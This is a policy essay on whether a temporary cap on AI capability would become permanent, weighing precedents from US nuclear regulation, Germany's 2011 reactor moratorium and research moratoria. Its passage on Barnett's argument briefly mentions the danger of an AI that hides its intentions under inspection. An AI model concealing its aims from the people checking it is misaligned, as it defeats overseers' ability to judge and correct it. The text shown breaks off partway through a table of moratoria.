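# Temporary technology caps that became permanent, and what they suggest about a cap on AI

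## The worry that a temporary cap on AI would never be lifted

A cap on artificial intelligence (AI) is a binding limit on how capable AI systems may be or on how much computing power developers may use to train them. Some researchers and politicians want a cap at roughly human level, which would let people keep using AI about as able as a skilled person but prohibit anyone from building superintelligence. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), a press release from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks.

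Many supporters describe such a cap as temporary. It would hold while researchers work on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably do what people intend. The objection is that the cap might become entrenched, meaning it would stay in place after its stated reason or intended end had passed. People would then give up the benefits of stronger AI instead of just delaying them.

### What a cap would forbid, and what the time is for

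Human level is an imprecise limit for AI. Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that AI is passing human abilities "in domain after domain". A system can be far ahead of people in one domain and behind them in another, so drafters set the limit in different places. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, summarises a US bill that would outlaw systems that match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, which puts the limit just below human level.

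*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superintelligence as a likely cause of human extinction. It would limit the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, rather than the model's measured ability. Training with more than 10²⁴ operations would be illegal. Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and anyone could train freely below that. Each year, developers need only about a third as many operations to reach the same ability, so the treaty would also restrict research into better training methods. Existing models would stay in use, as would narrow systems such as self-driving cars. The ban would start slightly below the amount of computation used to train DeepSeek-R1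 and gpt-oss-120B, which were near the frontier in 2025. A cap meant to prevent superintelligence can therefore restrict AI well before that point. Scher and colleagues intend this because they want to stop short of any AI that could automate AI research, which might then lead quickly to superintelligence.

How much time alignment needs is a matter of sharp dispute. Scher and colleagues think a halt might have to last decades. Training sets billions of numerical weights that nobody can read or adjust by hand to give a system a particular goal, and they doubt that even five years would be enough to learn how to control the result. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has a far smaller figure in mind. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, provided developers spend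 it on alignment. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much; he likens it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. (Amodei proposes a slower pace, and does not want a halt.)

If he is right that strong models are the best research material, each month of a late cap would improve safety more than a month of an early one. Scher and colleagues would answer that nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear, so governments that wait for the ideal moment to impose a cap may act too late.

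### Delayed benefits and lost benefits

Medicine is the usual example of what a cap postpones. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), imagines doctors regrowing the neurons that Alzheimer's disease destroys. These are forecasts, and capped systems could still do medical research, so the loss from a cap is the difference between what those systems achieve and what stronger ones would have achieved.

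When a cure is delayed, some patients lose its benefit entirely. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived just a few years later. People who caught the disease after that lost nothing by the wait, but the cure came too late for his father.

Even a cap that ends on schedule destroys some benefits for good. If stronger AI would have produced a treatment in 2030 and a cap delays it to 2032, lifting the cap does nothing for the patients who died in between. If the cap becomes permanent, everyone still waiting for the treatment loses it too. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is weighing a risky operation. Waiting may bring a better surgeon, but the patient could die in any month of the wait, and he puts the world's current toll at 170,000 deaths a day. That figure counts deaths from every cause, many of which stronger AI might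 never have prevented, so it is not an estimate of how many people a delay would kill. His life-expectancy model, built on this comparison, mostly favours short waits over long ones. A cap that never lifts corresponds to a patient who keeps postponing the operation until they die.

### Barnett's case that a pause could become indefinite

In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett set out the worry at length. He first divided past moratoria (halts announced as temporary) into those that ended quickly and those that became bans with no end date. His examples of the first kind were the 1974 voluntary halt to recombinant DNA research, which splices genes from different organisms; the 2014 moratorium on gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them; and the US Food and Drug Administration's partial moratorium on genetic screening in 2013. His examples of the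 second kind were the 1958 moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests, which a treaty turned into a lasting ban in 1963, and the moratoria around the world on human cloning and on germline editing, which makes genetic changes that a person's descendants inherit.

Sorting the cases by outcome is useful because it shows that both outcomes happen. It doesn't show how often each one does, because Barnett picked a handful of cases and did not survey them all. It also doesn't separate bans that lasted through inertia from bans that lasted because people still had good reason to want them. People still have good reason to want a ban on nuclear tests, for example, because fallout is as harmful now as it was in 1963.

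Barnett then described three routes to an indefinite pause on AI:

1. Governments could write one into law deliberately, out of the kind of fear that now surrounds human cloning.
2. They could impose a short pause and keep extending it, as happened with Germany's three-month nuclear moratorium of 2011.
3. They could leave AI development legal but pile up rules until it stopped in practice. Barnett's model was nuclear power in the United States, where capacity has stayed roughly flat since 1990, in part, he argued, because regulators could tighten requirements without any obvious limit.

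Barnett thought a pause on AI would naturally be extended, and his reasons are the core of the argument. A pause might end only when companies prove their systems safe. Barnett doubted they could do so even within decades, because nobody knows how to prove this and one of the main dangers is an AI that hides its intentions under inspection. Meanwhile, chips and training methods would keep improving. This unused progress, which researchers call an overhang, could cause a sudden jump in capability when the pause ended. A longer pause would make the jump bigger, which would strengthen the case for extending the pause again. Barnett also expected the pause to gain supporters who care little about alignment, such as workers afraid for their jobs and people who simply like things as they are.

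He put the chance of an indefinite pause at between 10 and 50 percent. He defined such a pause as legal restrictions on advanced AI that delay its spread by more than ten years and have no fixed, predictable expiry date. Advanced AI here means systems that can automate nearly all human intellectual labour at a running cost below $25 per subjective hour of work.

Barnett's range is his own judgement from 2023, with no model or count of cases behind it. A restriction that ended after eleven years would meet his definition, and so would a ban intended to be open-ended from the start. Because the range is the chance that such restrictions come about at all, by any route, it can't be used as the probability that a temporary cap, once in place, is not lifted. A drafter would want that second probability, but Barnett did not give it. He did say that he found a truly permanent halt, in which humanity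 never builds advanced AI, not particularly plausible.

Barnett doubted that a pause would be permanent because it would become harder to enforce. The price of computing power had halved every two or three years since 1945, so even a tenfold rise in the price of chips might delay AI by only a decade. Algorithms were improving faster still. To maintain a pause for more than a few decades, governments would have to monitor ever smaller computers and ever more ordinary research, which Barnett thought would probably require something close to a global police state. Critics replied that states and their citizens would abandon a pause before they accepted a police state. If they are right, the long pause he feared would usually end before it became permanent, though it might end because somebody cheated rather than because AI had become safe. Barnett answered that an indefinite pause would then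 be either infeasible or ruinous, and that either is a reason not to advocate one.

Some supporters of a moratorium do not see persistence as a failure. They want lasting rules against dangerous systems, with safe ones allowed as the evidence supports it. In their view, a restriction still in place in thirty years may be working as intended.

### How a short pause could harden

Bostrom restated the worry in 2026, in a list of fourteen ways a pause might backfire. In one of them, a brief moratorium "calcifies into a de facto permaban", or governments keep extending it without ever declaring it permanent. He doesn't estimate how likely this is, but he explains how it could happen without anyone wanting a permanent ban.

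People weigh immediate costs far more heavily than distant ones, so they may keep postponing the launch of superintelligence, as a swimmer keeps putting off getting into cold water. Delay could also continue without any weakness of will. If the people who control the decision are always fairly young and healthy, and never the old and sick who lose most from waiting, each group may prudently prefer to wait a few decades. By then, another group will hold power and have its own reasons for delay.

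Bostrom expects competition to keep a temporary pause from becoming permanent in most cases, and he compares pauses by how much competition each allows. A company that is ahead of its rivals can pause to use its lead for safety work, and that pause ends by itself when a rival catches up. A government moratorium can last longer than it should, especially if it grows out of a popular movement that stigmatises the idea of superintelligence. A tightly enforced global prohibition would stop development everywhere, and Bostrom thinks this increases the risk that the halt never ends.

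This is a problem for anyone drafting a cap, because a global cap is also the most likely to work. Pressure from outside a cap would undermine it as well as force it to end. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. Their treaty would therefore cover every country, under a council led by the United States and China.

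### From six months to no end date

When Barnett wrote, the best-known request was modest. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from March of that year, asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months and to write shared safety protocols in the meantime. The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) stressed that other AI research could continue. But the letter also hinted at a longer pause. It called for governments to impose a moratorium of unspecified length if the laboratories did not act quickly. A footnote gave examples of technologies on which society had already "hit pause", including human cloning and germline modification, both of which Barnett lists among the moratoria that became lasting bans.

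The Future of Life Institute's next proposal, its *Statement on Superintelligence*, had no fixed term. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) dates it to 22 October 2025. The statement calls for a prohibition that would stay until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. A stated test that must be met before a cap is relaxed or ended is a lift condition. In a comment that Hardin reproduces, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and said it merely requires adequate safety measures. Whether he is right depends on whether anyone could ever satisfy the condition, because a prohibition that could never be lifted would in practice be a ban.

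In 2026, members of the US Congress proposed open-ended limits on AI. A March bill from Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would halt the construction of AI data centers until Congress passes a law that "expressly terminates" the moratorium, according to the closing clause quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. The sponsors' own announcement, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, cites the 2023 letter in support of this halt, although the letter requested only six months. In September, Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill on superintelligence, which combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause on other advanced AI until a new federal agency has safety rules in force. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial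 superintelligence*, considers it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Amodei has meanwhile proposed legal speed limits on AI development, but calls a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Both campaigns were under way at the start of December, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

### Four checks for a precedent

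People on both sides of this argument cite historical cases, but the cases differ in what they can prove. A case fully supports the worry only if the restriction began as temporary, outlasted the reason for it, and was itself what held the technology back.

1. **Was the restriction meant to be temporary?** A ban that its authors intended to be permanent cannot show that temporary ones drift. If the Sanders and Casar bill became law and its ban on superintelligence stood for fifty years, that would be the plan working. Only the pause beside it could become entrenched.

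2. **Did it outlast its reason?** Age alone proves little, because a danger can be as old as the rule against it. This is often the hardest question to settle, since the people who want a restriction kept and the people who want it gone usually disagree about whether the danger has passed. With AI they may disagree about what would even count as evidence.

3. **Did the restriction itself, and not cost or demand, stop the technology?** Where a technology was too expensive, or few people wanted it, lifting the restriction would have brought little back, and the benefits that went missing are not a price of the restriction.

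4. **Who had to act to end it?** Every restriction has a default, which is what happens to it if nobody acts. The voluntary pause of the 2023 letter could have run out after six months unless the laboratories chose to prolong it. Under the data center bill the default runs the other way: Congress would have to agree on a new law and name the moratorium in it, and a deadlocked Congress would leave it in force, whatever had happened to the danger in the meantime.

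## How much of nuclear power's stagnation came from regulation

Two of Barnett's three routes to an indefinite pause on AI come from the history of nuclear power: the accumulation of rules in the United States and the German moratorium of 2011. No US authority ever ordered a lasting halt, so people disagree about how much of the stagnation came from rules and how much from costs and weak demand that would have stopped construction anyway. Germany closed working reactors by law, so the cause there is clear, but people disagree about whether the moratorium changed anything that an older law had not already settled.

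### From a rush of orders to none

American utilities began ordering large reactors in the mid-1960s, at first on fixed-price terms that lost the manufacturers money. Orders peaked at about forty in 1973. That year the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the federal agency that both promoted and regulated nuclear power, projected that reactors would supply 55.8 percent of US electricity by 2000. The actual share has been about 20 percent since the late 1980s, according to AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*. In it, Jeffrey Heninger uses the example of nuclear power to argue that regulation could stop AI while the rest of society carried on.

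Legal requirements had begun to tighten before the peak. In July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled for opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland. A new environmental law required agencies to weigh the environmental effects of their decisions, and the AEC had planned to do so in its hearings only when somebody raised an objection. The court ordered the agency to carry out its own full review of each plant, including those already under construction. The AEC issued almost no licences for about eighteen months while it rewrote its procedures.

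Critics also objected that the AEC both promoted nuclear power and regulated it. Congress split the agency, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) opened in January 1975 with regulation as its only job. That year the NRC settled the wording of a principle the AEC had introduced a few years earlier, that plant owners must keep radiation "as low as is reasonably achievable" (ALARA). An owner who already meets the legal dose limits must still reduce exposure wherever a reduction is reasonable.

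The number of regulatory guides on acceptable design and construction also grew, from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978, according to a count by the energy analyst Charles Komanoff that Pielke cites in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* Because a plant took many years to build, owners often had to change a design after they had poured the concrete. For example, after a worker checking for air leaks with a candle started a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975, the NRC required utilities to separate and protect the cables that control safety equipment.

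On 28 March 1979 a stuck valve and operator errors led to a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Little radiation escaped, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped issuing operating licences for about a year and drew up a long list of new requirements. Utilities were building about a third of the US fleet when the accident happened, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*. The median overnight cost of these plants (construction cost without interest) was 2.8 times that of plants finished before the accident, and they took 2.2 times as long to build. Pielke takes both figures from *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016).

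Utilities eventually cancelled more than a hundred reactors, including every one they ordered after 1973. Komanoff (1985) looked at the roughly fifty reactors that utilities finished, cancelled or kept building after 1982. He expected at most a handful to produce economical electricity and thought losses on the rest might reach $100 billion.

### How a safety standard can absorb savings

A regulatory ratchet is a pattern in which safety requirements are easy to add and seldom removed. The usual example is ALARA, the rule that radiation doses be kept "as low as reasonably achievable", because of the theory of radiation risk behind it. Under the linear no-threshold model, the risk of cancer rises in proportion to dose, starting from zero. Every reduction in dose therefore does some good, however small the dose already is, so where an owner can stop depends on what counts as "reasonably" achievable.

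The engineer Jack Devanney, in *Why Nuclear Power Has Been a Flop* (2020), argued that requiring "reasonable" safety measures makes cheap nuclear power impossible. Suppose electricity costs 5 cents per kilowatt-hour from coal and 4 cents from a reactor. If "reasonable" means whatever the reactor's owner can afford while staying competitive, the regulator can require safety measures that add a cent. If engineers then find a way to cut the cost by a cent, the regulator can require another cent of safety measures, so nuclear power never becomes cheaper than coal.

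A builder's savings lead to stricter safety requirements only if regulators judge what is "reasonable" by what owners can pay. Regulators can instead judge it by how much radiation dose the spending avoids. If they value avoiding one person-rem (one rem of radiation dose to one person) at $5,200, an owner should install shielding that avoids a person-rem for $3,000, but can refuse shielding that would cost $10,000 for the same result. A cheaper turbine changes neither decision, so the builder keeps the saving. The NRC has had a figure of this kind on paper since 1975, when it used $1,000.

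In practice, owners spent well beyond the official value for dose reduction. In July 2026 the NRC proposed to remove ALARA from its regulations, and in explaining why, it came close to conceding Devanney's point. It writes that the industry's own benchmarks for spending on dose reduction generally exceed the official value by a wide margin, and that people have often applied the standards "without a reasonable stopping point". It also admits that ALARA lends itself to selective or inconsistent enforcement. An owner who can't predict what an inspector will accept has good reason to overspend, so a vague standard can become stricter in practice without a new rule.

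Other parts of the NRC's history don't fit the ratchet well. For thirty years, the agency neither tightened nor loosened its dose limits. Around 1990 the International Commission on Radiological Protection, an expert body whose advice most countries follow, cut its recommended limit for workers from 5 rem a year to an average of 2. The NRC declined to follow. Its commissioners refused again in 2012 to prepare a cut, and in 2016 the agency abandoned a wider revision because it said existing rules already gave adequate protection. The NRC was just as unwilling to loosen its rules. In 2021 it rejected three petitions, filed in 2015, to abandon the linear no-threshold model.

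The savings from dropping ALARA also look small. The NRC estimates that its whole proposal, which includes dropping ALARA, would save the industry about $9.53 million a year. Two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia cost more than $30 billion. The estimate leaves out savings that the agency could not quantify, and it can't account for reactors that nobody designed because of the rule. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that ALARA itself made nuclear power unaffordable. If regulation did that, most of the added cost must have come from other requirements and from how they were applied during construction.

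### What raised the cost of building

Costs were rising long before the Three Mile Island accident, and safety rules do not explain all of the early rise. Montgomery and Quirk's *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power* links the increases before 1970 to bottlenecks. Costs then rose faster. Lovering and her co-authors found that overnight costs rose by about 23 percent a year among reactors begun between 1967 and 1972 and finished before the accident.

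Coal plants are a useful comparison for this period because their builders faced the same general inflation and interest rates. A Harvard and MIT team found that the capital cost of nuclear plants rose two to three times as fast as that of coal plants between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s (Multinational Monitor, 1986). A later study found that the two cost roughly the same in 1970. By the end of the decade, nuclear plants cost over 50 percent more than coal plants, even though coal plants now had expensive pollution controls. Something particular to nuclear power was therefore driving up its cost before 1979. New rules are the obvious explanation, but nuclear plants were also getting bigger and more complicated, and many of the companies building them had never built one.

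*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun et al., 2020) tried to separate these causes. It first examined 107 US plants and found that costs more than doubled with each doubling of the country's total nuclear capacity. Most technologies get cheaper with practice, but in three of the four standard designs studied, the first plant was the cheapest.

The paper also breaks down the cost of one standard Westinghouse plant into 61 items and compares 1976 with 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering services, supervision and temporary buildings, made up 72 percent of the increase, while the reactor design stayed the same. In 1988, the people who compiled the cost data attributed the increase to a proliferation of safety rules, owners' and designers' reactions to them, rework as designs kept changing, managers' preoccupation with inspections, and the low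 morale that resulted. They listed safety rules first, but this was a judgement by people close to the industry, and they didn't estimate how much each cause contributed.

Eash-Gates and colleagues modelled the cost of a single structure, the airtight steel and concrete containment building around the reactor, from 1976 to 2017. They attributed about 30 percent of its cost increase to safety staff, including NRC inspectors, interfering with work on site. They attributed roughly another 30 percent to research and development, mainly a redesign for passive cooling, which needs less action by operators in an emergency. That redesign made the steel shell five times thicker. The remaining 40 percent or so came from workers getting less done for reasons that regulations did not directly impose.

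The first figure covers the direct cost of one building, which accounted for 3 to 4 percent of the cost of a plant, so it shouldn't be read as regulation's share of the cost of nuclear power. In addition, 80 percent of the increase came after 1987, when US utilities were starting hardly any reactors. The figure is also too narrow a measure of regulation, because safety was one aim of the redesign and the researchers accept that rules may have contributed indirectly to the fall in productivity. Direct interference caused a substantial minority of the increase in the one structure they could model. Regulation's full share of plant costs was probably larger, but nobody has measured it.

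The evidence on productivity is mixed. Between 1976 and 1987, the amount of steel and concrete that nuclear workers installed per hour fell by 40 to 50 percent, far more than in construction generally. The sharpest drop came between 1979 and 1980, just after the Three Mile Island accident, which suggests that the new requirements mattered a great deal. Yet interviews at the time found that skilled workers were unproductive for 75 percent of their scheduled hours. In a survey at six plants, workers attributed 27 percent of unproductive time to missing materials and tools, which were the contractors' responsibility rather than the NRC's.

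### Why utilities stopped ordering

Demand also grew more slowly than utilities had expected. Until the early 1970s, US electricity use had been growing by about 7 percent a year, fast enough to double in a decade, and utilities ordered plants to match. Growth fell by more than half after the 1973 oil shock, leaving utilities with more reactors on order than they needed. They cancelled coal plants too. In the early 1980s they were paying around 15 percent interest on new bonds, which hurt nuclear power especially because reactors cost a lot to build and little to run. In 1976 California had also banned new reactors until the federal government approved a way to dispose of their waste.

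Utilities stopped ordering reactors before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, which counts against the popular view that the accident caused the industry's decline. They eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered after 1973, and the last of those orders came in 1978. The accident then made the surviving projects far more expensive, which gave utilities a strong reason not to resume ordering.

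Rules and interest rates also multiplied each other's effects. If a utility borrows at 10 percent and pays for a plant in equal yearly instalments, interest adds about 22 percent to the bill when construction takes five years. When it takes eleven years, matching the 2.2-fold delay that followed Three Mile Island, interest adds about 68 percent. The extra cost comes from both the delays regulators caused and the interest rates lenders charged, so any division between them is partly arbitrary.

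More recent history gives a cleaner test, because it shows what utilities did when they had permission. The American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule* blames the inefficiency of the licensing system that dates from 1989, under which only two reactors came into operation in nearly forty years. But between 2012 and 2018 the NRC licensed fourteen large reactors. Utilities finished two, at Vogtle. They abandoned two more at the VC Summer plant in South Carolina after spending $9 billion, and never began the other ten. Shale gas had by then made electricity cheap, and no reform of licensing would have changed that. (A defender of the ratchet can reply that decades of rules had already shaped the designs and their prices. That is true, but it means that faster approvals alone wouldn't have revived the industry.)

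### France and South Korea kept building

Lovering and her co-authors concluded that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive. They collected overnight construction costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, or 58 percent of all the reactors ever built. Costs rose rapidly in the United States, rose much less in many other countries, and fell in some periods and places. In South Korea they fell over the programme as a whole. If nuclear power were bound to become more expensive, US regulators would bear little of the blame for rising costs.

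Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, quickly objected that the study's overnight costs leave out interest, which is a large part of what a slow project costs. They also accused the study of using data selectively and ignoring problems with the French figures. Leaving out interest understates the full cost of nuclear power, but it does less to weaken the comparison between countries, since counting interest would probably widen the gap between slow American projects and quick Korean ones. The quality of the data is a more serious weakness, and not only for France. Eash-Gates and colleagues note that independently verified cost figures for China, Japan and South Korea are largely missing.

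France and South Korea each had a single state-controlled utility that ordered reactors in series. Eash-Gates and colleagues cite research showing that French costs fell when the same firm built several plants of the same model. In the United States, dozens of utilities bought from four reactor makers and hired their own architects and builders, so even plants with the same reactor differed in much of the rest of their design.

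Both countries also regulate radiation on principles much like ALARA. The international commission that most of the world follows calls the idea "optimisation" and treats it as fundamental. The wording of the rule therefore cannot explain why American construction stopped and theirs continued. The United States differed from them in whether requirements changed during construction, how many separate owners had to respond, and whether a government backed the costs.

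South Korea and France have both had problems with their nuclear programs. In 2012 South Korean investigators discovered that suppliers had forged safety certificates for reactor parts, so some of the country's low cost may have come from skipped safety checks. France began building a reactor at Flamanville in 2007, after a long gap in construction, and did not connect it to the grid until the end of 2024. When an industry stops building reactors, it loses the people who know how to build them, and that expertise is still missing after a government relaxes its rules.

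### Germany's three months

The German case looks much closer to a temporary cap that became permanent. In 2002 a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens banned new commercial reactors and limited each existing one to a quota of electricity equivalent to about 32 years of operation. On that schedule the last reactor would have closed in the early 2020s. In late 2010 Chancellor Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives by an average of twelve years.

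The extension had been in force for three months when an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima plant in Japan on 11 March 2011. Three days later, Merkel suspended the extension for three months. Owners had to shut the seven oldest reactors, and an eighth was already offline. At the end of June, parliament voted to close those eight for good and the other nine in stages by the end of 2022. The government kept the last three reactors open for a few extra months during the energy crisis after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and they shut on 15 April 2023.

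Germany's moratorium ran for its three months, and parliament then replaced it with a permanent law, so Barnett isn't quite right to treat it as a short pause that a government kept extending. If parliament had done nothing, the owners could have restarted their reactors. One owner, RWE, later won in court over its Biblis plant, partly because the authorities had not given the company a proper hearing before ordering the shutdown. The reactors stayed closed because a large majority chose to close them after a public debate, not because of inertia.

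That majority was returning to an old policy. Its end date of 2022 was close to the one the 2002 law implied, so the lasting effect of 2011 was to cancel an extension that had barely begun and to close eight reactors at once instead of as their quotas ran out. The moratorium may have helped the law pass by making closed reactors normal before parliament voted, but Fukushima and two decades of anti-nuclear politics would probably have produced a similar law without it. For someone drafting a cap, the German case is a warning about the risk of a temporary halt when many people already want a permanent one, but it is weak evidence that temporary halts become permanent by themselves.

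### What the missing reactors cost

Most estimates of the loss depend mainly on air pollution, since coal plants kill far more people per unit of electricity than reactors do. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen calculated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.84 million deaths worldwide between 1971 and 2009. They assumed that fossil fuels, nearly all coal, would have replaced the reactors, and that coal causes about 29 deaths per terawatt-hour. By their own range, the true rate could be anywhere from a quarter of that to four times as high.

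Kharecha and Hansen's figure measures the benefit of reactors that utilities built. Estimating the loss from reactors they didn't build requires assumptions about how many there would have been and what ran in their place, and both change over time. A reactor that a US utility cancelled in 1980 would mostly have displaced coal, while one it declined to build in 2015 would mostly have displaced gas, which by their estimates causes about a tenth as many deaths as coal.

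Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used hourly power plant data and a machine-learning model to estimate how Germany's grid would have run if the reactors closed after 2011 had stayed open. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. An early version of the study put the cost at about $12 billion a year, mostly from roughly 1,100 additional deaths a year from air pollution, while the published version gives a range of €3 billion to €8 billion. Even the lower figures far exceed any plausible estimate of the accident risk that Germany avoided. But these estimates assume that the reactors would otherwise have kept running. Compared with the 2002 law, which would have closed the same plants anyway, the yearly loss is similar but ends much sooner.

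Alexey Makarin, Nancy Qian and Shaoda Wang studied the worldwide effects of the 1986 accident at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. They found that construction of new nuclear plants fell sharply afterwards, especially in democracies, and that countries kept burning fossil fuels instead. They estimate the resulting loss at 318 million expected years of life worldwide, including 141 million in the United States. The American figure deserves caution because US utilities had placed no orders for new plants since 1978. Attributing the missing plants to Chernobyl requires assuming that orders would have resumed without the accident.

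These losses are real, and many of the benefits were lost for good rather than delayed. But none of the three studies isolates the effect of regulation. Kharecha and Hansen measure the value of nuclear power itself, Jarvis and his co-authors measure the effect of a deliberate closure, and Makarin and his co-authors measure the reaction to an accident. Attributing all of the losses to American safety rules would require evidence that the rules, rather than demand or bad management, kept the plants from being built.

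### Governments are now loosening the rules

If US nuclear rules ever worked as a cap, the cap has not proved permanent. In 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act with support from both parties. It lowered fees for some applicants and ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to rewrite its mission statement to say that regulation should not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which set a goal of 400 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2050, up from about 100. The order gave the NRC eighteen months to completely revise its regulations.

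That deadline fell on 23 November 2026. In March, NRC officials said they were on target (Nuclear News, *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline*, 2026). By September, the agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, expected the work to run well into 2027 (Murphy, *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*, 2026), which would mean that the NRC needs years to revise its rules even under a direct presidential order.

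Even so, much has changed. In March the NRC finished a new licensing framework for advanced reactors, more than a year before Congress's deadline (Nuclear News, *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*, 2026). In October it allowed applicants to rely on test data from military and Energy Department reactors, and it rewrote the procedure for contested hearings so that most would end in about a year. In November it narrowed the role of its independent safety committee to novel designs and major safety issues (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). The NRC also published a far larger proposal on reactor licensing in July, which runs to 553 pages (Patel, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, 2026).

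The NRC's *The Sunset Rule* (2025) also put conditional expiry dates into some of the agency's regulations. The agency chose provisions that were outdated, seldom used or duplicated elsewhere, so removing them is easy but saves builders little. One is a hearing procedure that the agency last used in the 1970s, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Confirms Effective Date of Direct Final Rule* (2026).

The NRC has proposed replacing ALARA with a graded system, in which owners take stricter measures as doses approach the legal limits. Fortune (2026) reports that the limits themselves would stay the same and that the Energy Department has already dropped ALARA. The NRC would also keep the linear no-threshold model, according to the American Institute of Physics. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026) argues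 that by keeping the model, the agency has confirmed the science behind the old rule, but that it gave in to political pressure on the rule itself. Morgan Lewis' *Up & Atom*, a running list of nuclear policy changes, had recorded no final rule on ALARA by early December.

The critics' complaint has some merit. In 2021 the NRC defended ALARA against the petitioners, and five years later it proposed to abolish it. In those years the evidence on low doses changed much less than the government's desire for more electricity. A restriction can be lifted, as well as kept, for reasons poorly connected to safety. Murphy also reports that the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, says Trump's orders have compromised the NRC's independence, which Nieh denies.

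Other countries have reversed themselves too. South Korea's president elected in 2022 dropped his predecessor's plan to phase out nuclear power. Sweden abolished its limit on the number of reactors from the start of 2024, and Belgium repealed its phase-out law in May 2025, after 22 years. Japan shut down all its reactors after Fukushima but had restarted fourteen by the end of 2025. Taiwan, by contrast, closed its last reactor in May 2025. Three months later, most voters in a referendum backed a restart, but turnout was too low for the result to count. The reversals came quickly where the reactors still stood. Germany has been dismantling its reactors, so a new government there could repeal the ban and still have no nuclear power for many years.

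### The four checks applied

The American case fails the first check, whether the restriction was meant to be temporary. The rules were permanent from the start, each with its own justification, and they accumulated. That weakens the case as a precedent for a temporary cap, but it remains relevant to a different danger, that a cap on AI could end on schedule and leave behind a licensing system that nobody can satisfy. Germany's moratorium passes the first check because it was meant to last three months.

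The second check is whether the restriction outlasted its reason. The NRC itself now says that the burden exceeded the benefit for much American spending on protection against very low radiation doses. The answer is disputed for the rest of the rules, as it is in Germany, where opponents of nuclear power never accepted that the danger had passed.

Regulation contributed to the American stagnation but was not enough to cause it alone, so nuclear power only partly passes the third check. Falling demand and expensive borrowing would have ended the boom of the early 1970s under almost any rules. Changes to requirements during construction then helped make reactors so costly that few utilities wanted another. In Germany, the restriction itself clearly closed the plants.

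The United States and Germany differ most on the fourth check, who had to act. American rules stayed in force unless the NRC, Congress or a president changed them, and for decades all three did little. German owners would have got their reactors back if parliament had done nothing, but it voted to keep them shut.

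## Which research moratoria were lifted and which stayed

Several research moratoria resemble the proposed cap on AI more closely than nuclear regulation does, because the people who imposed them called them temporary and named the event that would end them. The table lists three that ended, one still unresolved, and four restrictions that stayed. Two of those four are riders, provisions that lapse unless Congress includes them in each year's spending law. The 14-day limit on growing human embryos was never meant to be temporary, and cannabis is a drug rather than a field of research, but people cite both when they argue about limits that last.

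| Restriction | Start | Intended end | Actual end | Form | Who had to act to end it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA halt | July 1974 | An international conference | February 1975 | Voluntary | The scientists themselves | Graded safety rules from 1976 |
| Bird flu transmission pause | January 2012 | 60 days | January 2013 | Voluntary | The scientists themselves | Work resumed, with new US funding rules |
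| Gain-of-function funding pause | October 2014 | A new federal policy | December 2017 | Federal funding pause | White House and health department | Extra review for the riskiest grants |
| Second gain-of-function suspension | May 2025 | A new federal policy, due September 2025 | None announced by early December 2026 | Federal funding suspension | White House and funding agencies | Funding ban on some work, review for the rest |
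| Dickey-Wicker rider on embryo research | January 1996 | End of each budget year | None | Rider | Nobody, if Congress does not renew it | Renewed every year |
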